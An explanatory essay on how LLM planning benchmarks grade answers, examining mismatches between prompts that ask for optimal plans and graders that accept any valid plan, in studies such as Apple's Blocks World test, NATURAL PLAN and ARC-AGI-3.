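N² + 2N = (N + 1)² − 1

With one checker of each colour, a solution takes one jump and two slides. With four of each colour, it takes 16 jumps and eight slides, or 24 moves in total. No checker can return to where it was, so a solution can't contain a detour. Checking that a solution is valid therefore also checks that it is optimal, as with the Slitherlink tasks in the 2023 planning competition.

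| Puzzle | Did the June prompt ask for the minimum? | Can a valid plan be longer than the minimum? | Could the checker accept a plan that the prompt ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker Jumping | Yes | No | No |
| Towers of Hanoi | No | Yes | No |
| River Crossing | No | Yes | No |

Only Blocks World had a mismatch that could affect which answers passed.

### What did the critics object to?

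Most of the criticism was about other faults. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) was the best-known reply. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and described it as full of errors. Some of its points still hold up, so each is worth checking.

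Its strongest point is that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. The models scored zero on these puzzles. In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues write that these sizes need a boat for four, and they limit their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They add that most models already fail with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings.

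The argument about output length is weaker. Opus and Lawsen pointed out that the number of moves in Towers of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, and argued that the models ran out of tokens. They estimated the tokens needed for N disks as about 5(2ᴺ − 1)², assuming that a model writes out the whole sequence again at every step. But the prompt requires a complete list only for each solution the model explores. The formula also gives a limit of six disks for 64,000 tokens, although their paper gives seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, though by this formula it would have needed about 325,000 tokens.

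Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, made a more careful estimate, allowing about eight tokens per move and counting each move once. The 8,191 moves for 13 disks then take about 65,500 tokens, which is just over the limit. This is a good reason not to test 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes in their revision. It doesn't explain a collapse at seven or eight disks, because the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that on eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the model could have run out of space.

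A model may also give up before it reaches any limit. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that generating all 1,023 moves by hand was "impossible" and began looking for a shortcut. Goedecke argued that this also explains why models use fewer reasoning tokens on larger puzzles. He later added a good objection from readers that he had concentrated on Towers of Hanoi and neglected puzzles where models fail without having to write such long lists of moves.

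At eight tokens per move, the shortest Blocks World plan for 40 blocks takes about 630 tokens, and the 440-move plan takes about 3,500. Block names and punctuation might double these figures, but both plans would still be far below the 64,000-token limit. A model could reach that limit only if it also wrote a lot of reasoning.

Khan and colleagues calculated that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete all 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. They argued that the researchers should have compared the scores with a baseline of this kind. In Blocks World, a model that reliable would complete a 59-move plan more than 99% of the time, so a score of zero on 30 blocks must come from a much higher error rate or some other cause.

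Khan and colleagues also objected that the models couldn't write and run code. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With tools, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to study how models reason, and that running a standard program would reveal little about that. The two groups partly disagree about what the test is for. A model with tools may well be more useful, but the study didn't measure usefulness.

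At least one critic noticed the mismatch over optimality. The comment by Opus and Lawsen did not mention it when it first appeared on 10 June 2025, but a revision of 16 June raises it in a section called "The Optimality Question". In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply to five criticisms, on context limits, random sampling, River Crossing, supplying the algorithm, and tools. None of the replies is about the difference between the shortest plan and any valid plan.

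### Could the mismatch explain the collapse?

The grading can't have caused the collapse in Blocks World. The simulator never rejected a plan for being too long, so a model that scored zero hadn't found a valid plan in any of the attempts that counted. It would also have scored zero if the researchers had graded the same answers for optimality.

The smallest puzzle shows that the models' failures had little to do with plan length. DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block puzzle only 44.1% of the time, even though the checker would have accepted a plan of eight moves or even 20. It scored zero on the same puzzle with the temperature set to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. Shojaee and colleagues cite this as evidence that randomness in sampling doesn't cause the collapse. But repeated attempts at that setting are almost identical, so the zero may be one bad answer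 counted many times.

The mismatch also can't explain why "The Illusion of Thinking" reported a collapse on all four puzzles, because only in Blocks World could a plan pass the checker without meeting the June instructions.

Because the check accepted any valid plan, the scores above zero measure how often a model found a valid plan. They can't show how often it found the shortest one, which the June prompt asked for. "The Illusion of Thinking" also plots accuracy against the minimum number of moves, which it calls *compositional depth*. For 30 blocks that minimum is 59, but a model could pass with 255 moves, so its solution may have been several times longer than the plotted depth.

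The word "minimum" could still have affected the models' answers. A model trying to find the shortest plan might run out of tokens before finishing, or abandon a plan that would have passed. It might also look for a more direct plan and make fewer mistakes because it has fewer moves to write. Either effect would change the number of valid plans and could shift the puzzle size at which accuracy reaches zero. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened, because the researchers don't report testing the same models on the same puzzles with and without the word.

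## In which direction does a mismatch move a score?

A score overstates a model's ability at the stated task when the grader accepts plans that the prompt rules out, and understates it when the grader rejects plans that the prompt allows. The same score can also overstate one skill and understate another, because the wording of the prompt can change what the model writes.

### Four combinations of prompt and grader

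| | The grader accepts any valid plan | The grader accepts only optimal plans |
|---|---|---|
| **The prompt asks for any valid plan** | Match: the score is the share of tasks with a valid plan | Mismatch: the score is too low for the stated task |
| **The prompt asks for an optimal plan** | Mismatch: the score is too high for the stated task | Match: the score is the share of tasks with an optimal plan |

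Suppose a model answers the four-block puzzle with the eight-move plan. If the prompt asks for any valid plan and the grader accepts any valid plan, the answer rightly passes. Apple's Towers of Hanoi test had this combination. Its score measures how often a model did what the prompt asked, but not whether the solutions were short.

If the prompt asks for the shortest plan and the grader accepts nothing longer, the eight-move plan fails, which is the correct result for the stated task. The optimal track of the International Planning Competition uses this rule. However, a plan with one wasted move gets the same zero as a plan with an illegal move.

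If the prompt asks for the shortest plan but the grader accepts any valid one, the eight-move plan passes when it should fail. Apple's June 2025 Blocks World test had this mismatch. Conversely, if the prompt asks for any plan that works but the grader rejects the eight-move plan for being too long, the model gets no credit even though it followed its instructions.

### How much does a lenient grader add?

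Let v be the share of tasks on which the model gives a valid plan, and let q be the share of those valid plans that are optimal. When the prompt asks for an optimal plan, the model succeeds at the stated task on a share vq of the tasks. A validity-only grader reports v instead, so it overstates success by

v − vq = v(1 − q)

A grader that accepts any valid plan can give a model too high a score when the prompt asks for an optimal one. If 80% of the model's answers are valid and three quarters of those are optimal, the model scores 80% instead of 60%. In Kumar and Cohen's grid test, a validity-only score would have been 12 points too high for a prompt that asked for the shortest path.

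The same score can be too low as a measure of whether the model can find any valid plan. Let u be the share of tasks the model would solve if the prompt asked only for a working plan. As with Apple's June prompt, asking for the minimum could make v lower than u if the model runs out of tokens while looking for a shorter plan. It could also make v higher than u if a more direct plan leaves less room for mistakes. A researcher can't calculate u from the answers to a prompt that asked for the minimum.

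### How two models can swap places

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each attempt 100 tasks, and the prompt asks for the shortest plan every time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans | 70 | 45 |
| Valid but longer plans | 5 | 45 |
| Invalid plans | 0 | 10 |
| Unfinished answers | 25 | 0 |
| Score from a validity-only grader | 75 | 90 |
| Score from an optimality grader | 70 | 45 |

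The validity-only grader ranks B first, 90 to 75, while the optimality grader ranks A first, 70 to 45. Accepting any valid plan adds only five points to A's score but doubles B's, because 93% of A's valid plans are optimal and only half of B's are.

The two graders rank the models differently when B has more valid plans but the ratio of A's q to B's is larger than the ratio of B's v to A's. Here B has 1.2 times as many valid plans as A, but A's q is almost 1.9 times B's. If both models had the same q, the validity-only grader would inflate both scores by the same factor and rank the models correctly.

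B's higher score doesn't show that it is better at finding valid plans, because 25 of A's answers are unfinished and A may have been looking for shorter plans when it ran out of tokens. Suppose A would finish 20 of those 25 tasks if the prompt asked for any valid plan, and B's results would stay the same. A would then score 95 to B's 90. A's reported score of 75 would be five points above its success at the stated task and 20 points below its ability to find a valid plan. A would beat B on both matched tests, even though B scores higher on the mismatched one.

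The answers may also be unfinished because A was never on track to find a valid plan, in which case a more relaxed prompt wouldn't have helped.

### Does the distortion grow with the size of the problem?

It often will, because a longer plan has more places for a wasted move. As a simple calculation, suppose each move a model makes has a 99.5% chance of keeping the plan valid, and each move in a valid plan has a 1% chance of introducing a detour. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the moves as independent and ignores the extra moves that detours add.

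| Moves in the shortest plan | Valid plans (v) | Share of valid plans that are optimal (q) | Optimal plans (vq) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 93% | 90% | 7 points |
| 59 | 74% | 55% | 41% | 33 points |
| 110 | 58% | 33% | 19% | 39 points |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.05% | 8 points |

The overstatement rises from 7 points to a peak of about 39, then falls because the model produces few valid plans for the largest puzzles. The ratio of the validity score to the optimality score keeps growing, however, from 1.07 at seven moves to about 150 at 500 moves. A chart of accuracy against puzzle size would therefore show a much slower decline with a grader that accepts any valid plan.

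Real models don't have to follow this pattern, because they may use one method at every size. In Apple's version of Blocks World, a model that always moves the whole left stack twice uses one move too many, whether the puzzle has four blocks or 40. None of its valid plans is optimal, so the overstatement equals v at every size. The overstatement would be zero at every size for a model that always used the optimal method.

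The distortion disappears when the model produces no valid plans, as in the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported, or when every valid plan is optimal, as in Checker Jumping.

### Grading against one reference plan

Some graders accept only an answer that matches a single stored plan. This can be stricter than testing for optimality. The circle of ten two-block towers from earlier has ten optimal plans, one for each block that can go to the table first, and a grader with one stored plan would reject the other nine. The four-block puzzle has only one seven-move plan, so an exact-match grader and an optimality test would accept the same answer.

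If the prompt asks for any valid plan, an exact-match grader understates success by v(1 − r), where v is the share of answers that are valid and r is the share of those valid answers that match the reference. The size of this error depends partly on luck, since a model gets no credit for a valid plan that differs from the one in the answer key.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known planning test of this kind. It has 1,600 tasks about planning trips, 1,000 about meeting friends around San Francisco, and 1,000 about finding a free slot in people's calendars. A program extracts the dates, places and times from the model's answer and checks that every one matches a "golden plan".

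Zheng and colleagues had a sensible reason for this, since they say they added enough constraints to the trip and calendar tasks to leave only one solution. When that works, the golden plan is the only valid plan, so no mismatch is possible.

Grading against a single reference answer can lower a model's score when a task has several valid answers. In a calendar task from the paper's appendix, Harold is free all day and Patrick has several meetings. The prompt asks for a half-hour slot between 9:00 and 17:00 and ends with "Find a time that works for everyone's schedule and constraints." Patrick is free at 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The reference answer is 9:30, so a model that answers 12:00 has solved the stated task but scores zero. A model that picked one of the six slots at random would always give a valid answer but score about 17%.

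Another of their calendar tasks avoids this with one extra sentence. Gerald and Melissa share five free half-hour slots, but the prompt includes the statement that the group wants to meet at its earliest availability. Only 9:30 meets that requirement, and the grader accepts only 9:30. A model might guess from the five worked examples in its prompt that Harold and Patrick should also meet as early as possible, but their task doesn't include that instruction.

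The meeting tasks have a similar problem, even though they ask for an optimal plan, one that meets as many friends as possible. In the printed example, John is available in the morning, and Joseph and Andrew are in different places in the late afternoon. Joseph needs 105 minutes and leaves at 18:30, so a visitor can't see both him and Andrew. The reference plan meets John and Joseph, but a plan that meets John and Andrew also reaches the maximum of two friends.

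A grader can avoid rejecting that answer by counting the friends met instead of comparing schedules. *Roles with Rails* (2026), which uses Natural Plan to test teams of AI agents, describes a score for the meeting tasks based on the number of valid meetings in the model's plan and in the reference route. For trips, the model's plan must still have the same cities and lengths of stay as the reference, in the same order, and a single difference reduces the exact score to zero.

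### What went wrong with the trip labels?

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) inspected Natural Plan by hand after noticing that models did well on calendar tasks and badly on trip tasks. They confirmed that some calendar tasks have several valid answers but only one label. They also found that the trip labels count a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city the traveller leaves.

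This may explain an odd result in their experiments. GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on trip planning, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. The two models were fairly close on the other two tasks, with 83% and 93% on calendars and 85% and 84% on meetings. A 93-point gap on trips alone looks more like a difference in how the models count days than in how well they plan, though La Malfa and colleagues don't test this directly.

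But I wouldn't call these labels simply wrong. One printed task asks for a 14-day trip with five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence. The stays add up to 16 days, so the trip fits only if both travel days count twice. If a model counts them once, no plan can fit, and it could have detected this from the numbers.

Many of the rejected trips were invalid under any reading of the task. Zheng and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4o's failed trips and attributed seven to flights that don't exist and three to wrong dates. In one of the three, the model planned an eight-day trip that lasted until day 10, which a less strict grader than exact match should also reject.

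Other researchers think the strictness matters more. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fully valid itineraries get zero because they differ from the single reference. This conflicts with the claim that each trip has only one solution. The three-city examples that Zheng and colleagues print do have only one, so valid alternatives are more likely on longer trips with more flight connections.

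Zhang and colleagues instead score an itinerary by the share of constraints it satisfies. This gives credit to valid alternatives, but also to plans that don't work. An itinerary that meets four of five constraints gets 80%, even if the fifth was to see a friend who has already left the city. GPT-4o scored 55.7% on trip planning with this measure, compared with 3.7% under exact match in the original study. The two studies used different prompts and limits, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from valid plans that exact match rejected and how much from partial credit for broken ones.

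A language model can also act as the grader. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instructs the judging model to test whether a plan satisfies the goal and constraints, and not to penalise it for departing from the reference. Human annotators considered 54 plans correct but different from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 50 of them (92.6%), whereas an exact-match grader would have rejected all 54.

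The disadvantage of such a judge is that it can give different verdicts on the same answer. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The success rates differed by 6.8 points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points on meeting planning. For a calendar task, a few lines of code could check whether everyone is free and would give the same verdict every time.

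### Scoring the number of actions

Some interactive tests give partial credit based on how many actions a model takes. A prominent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI. Each game has several levels. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can generate any number of reasoning tokens between moves without lowering its score.

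The current rules are on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* page. Let a be the number of actions the model takes to complete a level, and h the number taken by the median person among the first-time players who completed it (the slower of the two middle players if their number is even). The score for the level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes as many actions as the human baseline gets 100% for the level. Taking twice as many actions gives 25%, taking ten times as many gives 1%, and not finishing the level gives zero.

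The formula in the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it. This would allow a level score of about 132%, although the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a study that uses the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring, as in the formula above. A model therefore reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline.

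The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed. The total score is the average over all games.

Under these rules, a model that wins a game can score lower than one that doesn't. For example, suppose model X completes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, so it scores 25%. Model Y matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. To beat Y, X would have to exceed the human action count by less than about 22%.

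Squaring the ratio makes this kind of reversal more likely. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls the rule a "quadratic exploration penalty". Suppose all the longer plans from the invented models A and B have the same optimality gap. If each plan scored C*/C, as in the planning competition's satisficing track, A would overtake B only if the longer plans were more than 60% longer than optimal. If each plan scored (C*/C)², A would overtake B at just over 26%. The foundation chose the square because it thought 50% was too much credit for taking twice as many actions as a person.

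### What do the players know about the scoring?

The technical report prints the full system prompt, the standing instruction that every model gets. It begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to reply and doesn't mention the number of actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) confirms that models aren't told how the test will score them or shown their score as they play.

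Read literally, the prompt is mismatched with the grader. The model is told to win, but it loses three quarters of the credit if it wins with twice as many actions as a person needs. The grader is less strict than an optimality test, because an inefficient win still gets some credit and the standard is a typical human rather than the shortest possible solution.

The designers' defence is that they want to measure efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* defines intelligence as efficiency in exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning. By that definition, a program that wins by trying thousands of moves hasn't shown much intelligence, and a score that counted only wins wouldn't distinguish it from a program that wins efficiently. The action count also lets the foundation compare people and machines on one scale.

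This is a better argument for ARC-AGI-3 than it would be for Blocks World. A Blocks World prompt contains all the rules, so an extra move only makes the plan longer. In an unfamiliar game, an extra move may be an experiment, and the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed to understand the game. The foundation also wants to know whether a model can decide for itself what to aim for, and a prompt that listed the scoring criteria would partly tell it.

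The human testers didn't know about the action count either. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models got the same information. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the incentives differed slightly. Testers received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session. Playing slowly left less time for the next game, so testers had at least a weak reason to avoid wasted moves.

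I think the defence succeeds if readers take the score to measure how efficiently a model plays when nobody asks it to be efficient. The score doesn't show how efficiently the model could play, because a low score on a completed level might mean that the model needed all those actions to work out the rules, or that it worked them out early but had no reason to save actions.

The foundation has already softened its standard once. It originally used the second-best human player as the baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without the relevant information, and the wrong choice could rule out the lowest action count, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. The foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap for each level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't lower the score of an otherwise excellent game too much. Scores rose by only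 about half a percentage point. The scale is still demanding for people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, which makes sense because each level's baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on it.

The unstated criterion no longer holds back the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in its best run, which used OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's earlier reasoning. With that system and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The best score with ARC Prize's standard set-up was 62.7%, so how a model keeps track of its earlier work can greatly affect its score even under the same scoring rule.

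### Hidden limits on the number of actions

A test can also reward efficiency by stopping a model that takes too many actions. ARC-AGI-3 stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level, according to its technical report. The report describes the effect on scores as negligible, since a model that finished the level any later would earn less than 4% for it.

That is true for the level itself, but the model may also lose its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight. Suppose a model needs six times as many actions as the human baseline on the first of five levels and then matches the baseline on the other four. It would score about 94% for the game without the limit, but zero if the limit ends the whole game.

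The same thing can happen in a test that counts any valid plan as a success. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tell the model to minimise the number of actions. They report the share of tasks it solves with a valid plan and a score equal to the optimal length divided by the length of the model's plan. Readers can therefore see how often the model succeeds and how much longer its plans are than optimal ones.

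In the interactive version, however, the model has a limited number of calls to the simulator and doesn't know the limit. For a solvable task, the limit is three times the length of the shortest plan or 20 calls, whichever is larger. Looking at the state uses a call, just as an action does. If the shortest plan has ten actions, the model gets 30 calls. A careful model might use four calls to read the task, look at the state before every action, and use one last call to submit its answer. It could finish a 12-action plan in 29 calls, but a 13-action plan would take 31 and count as a failure. A model that never looked at the state could finish a plan of up to 25 actions.

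## How do language models score when optimality is graded?

When plans are graded for both validity and optimality, models' results vary widely by task. In one set of Blocks World problems, every valid plan from Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also optimal, but in another set from the same study, only 28% of its valid plans were. Whether the most obvious way to reach the goal is also the shortest seems to matter more than the length of the plan, which doesn't explain the difference.

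### Early results

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) tests validity and optimality separately on 600 Blocks World problems, and in each test the grading criterion matches the instructions in the prompt. In the first test, the model receives the rules and one solved problem and has to produce a plan, and any valid plan counts. In the second, the prompt also includes a cost for each action, an instruction to minimise the total cost, and an optimal plan as the example. The grader accepts only valid plans with the lowest possible cost.

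GPT-4 solved 206 problems in the first test and 198 in the second. InstructGPT-3, an older model, solved 41 and 35. The differences are small, but we can't use them to work out what share of the valid plans were optimal, because the models answered a different prompt in each test. For the second test, Valmeekam and colleagues report only the number of optimal plans, not the number that were valid but too long.

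GPT-4 produced some plans that were longer than necessary in the first test. In one printed example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. Four actions are enough, two to put yellow on the table and two to put orange on red. GPT-4 moved red to the table first, so its plan took six actions and had an optimality gap of 50%. The grader marked this plan as a success, which was correct because the prompt hadn't asked for the shortest plan.

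*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI’s o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) graded the same answers for both validity and optimality. It used ten problems from each of six domains, and its prompts asked for "an optimal plan". In Blocks World, OpenAI's o1-preview produced ten valid plans, nine of them optimal. In Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, it produced nine valid plans, seven of them optimal. In the one Grippers problem it failed, the balls were already in the right room, so the optimal plan had no actions, but o1-preview moved them to another room.

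A longer plan can also come from misunderstanding the rules. Wang and colleagues found that o1-preview sometimes planned as if robots could move only between rooms with neighbouring numbers, although the rules let them go directly to any room. A model that makes this mistake may look for the shortest route and still return one that is too long.

Their figures for the other models are less reliable. They write that GPT-4 solved 70% of the Grippers problems and 20% optimally, which would mean that five of its seven valid plans were longer than necessary. Their table lists eight such plans. For o1-mini, they write that all eight valid plans were optimal, but the table lists two as suboptimal. Even where the text and table agree, one plan changes the score by ten percentage points.

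### Google DeepMind's Blocks World study

In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues published a much more detailed study of plan quality. They gave Gemini 3 Pro problems with an unlimited table and towers of up to about 1,000 blocks. In most of these problems, the goal is to stack certain target blocks in a given order. The other blocks can end up anywhere that isn't in the way.

The prompt contains the rules in PDDL (the standard language for describing planning problems), one solved example and the new problem. The instruction is to "Provide only the correct pddl plan", with no request for the shortest one. But the example solution is optimal, because it moves only the three blocks that have to move, each of them once. One block goes straight to its final position instead of being put on the table first. This example may have led Gemini to keep its plans short.

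The success rate counts any valid plan, so it matches the task in the prompt. The optimal share shows how often the model finds a shortest plan without being explicitly asked for one.

#### How the cost formula works

For problems with at most one target in each tower, Bohnet and colleagues calculate the optimal cost as

C* = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

T is the set of target blocks, |T| is the number of targets, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Each block on top of a target has to move at least once, which takes two actions. Every target except the bottom one also has to move, which takes two more actions. A plan that clears the targets and then stacks them moves each of these blocks exactly once, so no plan can be shorter.

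For example, one problem has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block b3 on block b16. There are seven blocks on top of b3 and three on top of b16, so the optimal cost is

2 · 7 + 2 · 3 + 2 · (2 − 1) = 22

Gemini's plan had exactly 22 actions.

The formula doesn't quite fit the High Towers problems, which each have one target. With one target, the formula always gives an even number, but the optimal plan lengths listed for these problems are all odd. The goal is probably to pick up the target, which would add one action.

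#### Valid and optimal plans in the four sets

| Problem set | What makes the problems harder | Problems | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Taller towers, with one target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Grand Challenge | More towers, taller towers and more targets | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Harvest | More towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | More towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

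In High Towers and Grand Challenge, all 29 valid plans were optimal, including one with 619 actions. Fifteen of the invalid plans in these two sets also had the optimal number of actions, which suggests that Gemini often had the right method but made a mistake while writing out the moves.

Bohnet and colleagues write in the main text that Gemini's successful plans for Harvest stay exactly at the optimal cost, but the appendix contradicts this. Gemini produced valid plans for 14 of the 43 problems. Nine were optimal, which matches the reported figure of 21% of problems solved optimally. The largest of these stacked 104 targets in 766 actions. The other five valid plans were longer than necessary, with optimality gaps of 0.3%, 19%, 21%, 24% and 70%.

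In the main text, Bohnet and colleagues report a success rate of about 58% for Interleaved Harvest and describe it as matching standard Harvest. The appendix gives 18 valid plans out of 50 (36%) for the interleaved set and 14 out of 43 (33%) for the standard one, and nothing in it explains the 58%. The appendix counts are the better evidence because the individual plans are listed there. They also support the main comparison, since the success rates are similar while the optimal share falls from 21% on the standard set to 10% on the interleaved one.

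The Harvest plans that were longer than optimal all came from problems with 29 or more targets, where only four of the nine valid plans were optimal. Every valid plan for up to 24 targets was optimal. Long plans for problems with few targets were also optimal. In Grand Challenge, Gemini found an optimal plan of 536 actions for 12 targets.

The worst Harvest plan took 456 actions instead of 268, for 34 targets. Gemini may have put every block on the table and then built the goal tower, which would take about 440 actions with 34 towers averaging 6.5 blocks.

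#### Why two targets in a tower make optimal plans harder to find

In the interleaved problems, each tower has one target above another, and the shortest plan sometimes has to move a target straight to its final position while clearing the tower. Suppose S1 is on top of D1, S2 is on top of D2, and the goal is a tower with S1 at the bottom, followed by S2, D1 and D2. The shortest plan puts S1 on the table, moves S2 directly onto S1, and then adds D1 and D2. This takes eight actions, while putting both S1 and S2 on the table first takes ten.

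The cost formula for this set assumes that a planner can use this shortcut. Bohnet and colleagues say that the deeper targets come first in the goal tower, which would rule out the shortcut if the order runs from the bottom up. But LAMA found valid plans at exactly the formula's cost for the five smallest problems, so the formula seems right.

Thirteen of Gemini's 18 valid interleaved plans were longer than optimal. Most had gaps of 25% to 35%, with a full range of 20% to 46%. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. Putting every upper target on the table would add about two actions per tower, but Gemini's longer plans had 2.5 to five extra actions per tower, so the model must have wasted other moves as well.

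Size alone doesn't explain these results either. Gemini found an optimal plan for 72 towers, with 144 targets and 788 actions, but its plan for eight towers had a gap of 31%.

#### The same problems without blocks

The researchers also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with nodes and links instead of blocks and towers, to test whether Gemini was relying on what it already knew about Blocks World. The four permitted operations correspond to the usual four actions, so the optimal costs stay the same.

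In High Towers and Grand Challenge, every valid plan for the graph version was also optimal. In Harvest, most valid plans weren't optimal, but many came close. Seven of the nine suboptimal plans listed in the appendix had two extra actions, which amount to one wasted move. One of these seven took 768 actions when 766 would have been enough, an optimality gap of 0.3%. The gap is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of plans that are optimal.

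#### Did Gemini beat the classical planners?

With the same 60-second limit as A*, LAMA solved five of the 43 Harvest problems, and its plans got steadily worse. With 24 targets, its plan took 284 actions, while Gemini's took the optimal 188. One of the tables lists A* as solving the smallest High Towers problem, which takes five actions, although Bohnet and colleagues write that A* solved none.

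LAMA's interleaved plans were less efficient than Gemini's from 12 towers onwards, but with eight and ten towers LAMA's plans were optimal and Gemini's weren't. With eight towers, for example, LAMA took 84 actions and Gemini took 110. Bohnet and colleagues describe LAMA's plans as consistently less efficient, which overstates Gemini's advantage.

LAMA and A* are also general-purpose planners, which have to work on any problem written in PDDL. A short program written for these problems could clear the targets, stack them and get an optimal plan every time, except in the interleaved set. The results show that Gemini can often find and use this simple structure without being told about it, but not that it is better at optimal planning in general.

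### Tests that ask for short plans

The program in *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) takes an ordinary planning problem, finds an optimal plan, and then adds constraints that rule that plan out. In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball. The shortest route goes through a green door and takes four actions. The constraints require the green door to stay locked and a purple box to be in another room at some point, which raises the minimum to 14 actions.

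The model must produce an optimal plan, which the prompt defines as a valid plan that is no longer than any other valid plan. The verifier first checks whether the model's plan is valid, then compares its length with the optimal length, which an optimal planner has already calculated. It grades the plan as invalid, suboptimal or optimal. The verifier is lenient about formatting and replaces any action it doesn't recognise with the most similar one in the rules.

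Performance fell quickly as the researchers added constraints. In Blocks World, the share of problems that OpenAI's o3 solved optimally fell as follows, with 30 problems at each level:

| Constraints | Problems o3 solved optimally |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

Mantenoglou and colleagues chart the shares of valid and optimal plans together for all five of their domains. With ten constraints, most of the models failed to find any valid plan for most problems, so much of the decline comes from invalid plans rather than wasted moves. For the problem with the red ball, the printed answers from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are all invalid. In o3's plan, the agent tries to pick up a box that it isn't facing, and DeepSeek-R1's plan never takes the box to the required room.

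*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) used much easier problems about combining software services. A service can run only when all its inputs are known, so a plan may need to include asking the user for a value or running another service first. A program called NL2Flow creates and grades the problems. It produced 2,296, none of which needs more than eight actions.

The prompt includes the sentence "The shorter plan is preferable." This is weaker than asking for an optimal plan, because a longer plan is still acceptable. Kang used an optimal planner to find the shortest plans and reported the valid and optimal shares separately, which suits this wording. On the problems that had a solution, the best model, Llama-3.1-405B, produced valid plans for 85% and optimal plans for 69%, so about four in five of its valid plans were optimal.

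Kang also tried two ways of describing the same problems. When the prompt described each service in full sentences, Llama-3.3-70B's plans were valid on 77% of problems and optimal on 64%. With a shorter list format, the scores were 60% and 46%. Both fell by about the same number of points, so the format mainly affected whether the model found a valid plan. All four scores include problems with no solution, where the correct answer is that no plan exists.

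When tools have different prices, the shortest plan may not be the cheapest. *CostBench* (2025) tests whether models can find the cheapest way to complete a task with software tools. On tasks that needed eight steps, GPT-5 scored highest but matched the cheapest path less than 75% of the time. Some models also made unnecessary tool calls, which added to their costs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* includes a similar test, in which the prompt lists each tool's price and the researchers add attractive options that cost more.

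### Studies that count any valid plan

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) measured how many problems models can solve, without requiring optimal plans. They used 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The prompt requires a valid plan and doesn't mention its length, and VAL checks whether the plan is valid, so the grading matches the prompt.

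In the latest version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, and 204 for LAMA. The planners had 30 minutes per problem, which makes this a stronger comparison than one with a 60-second limit. GPT-5 solved 205, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

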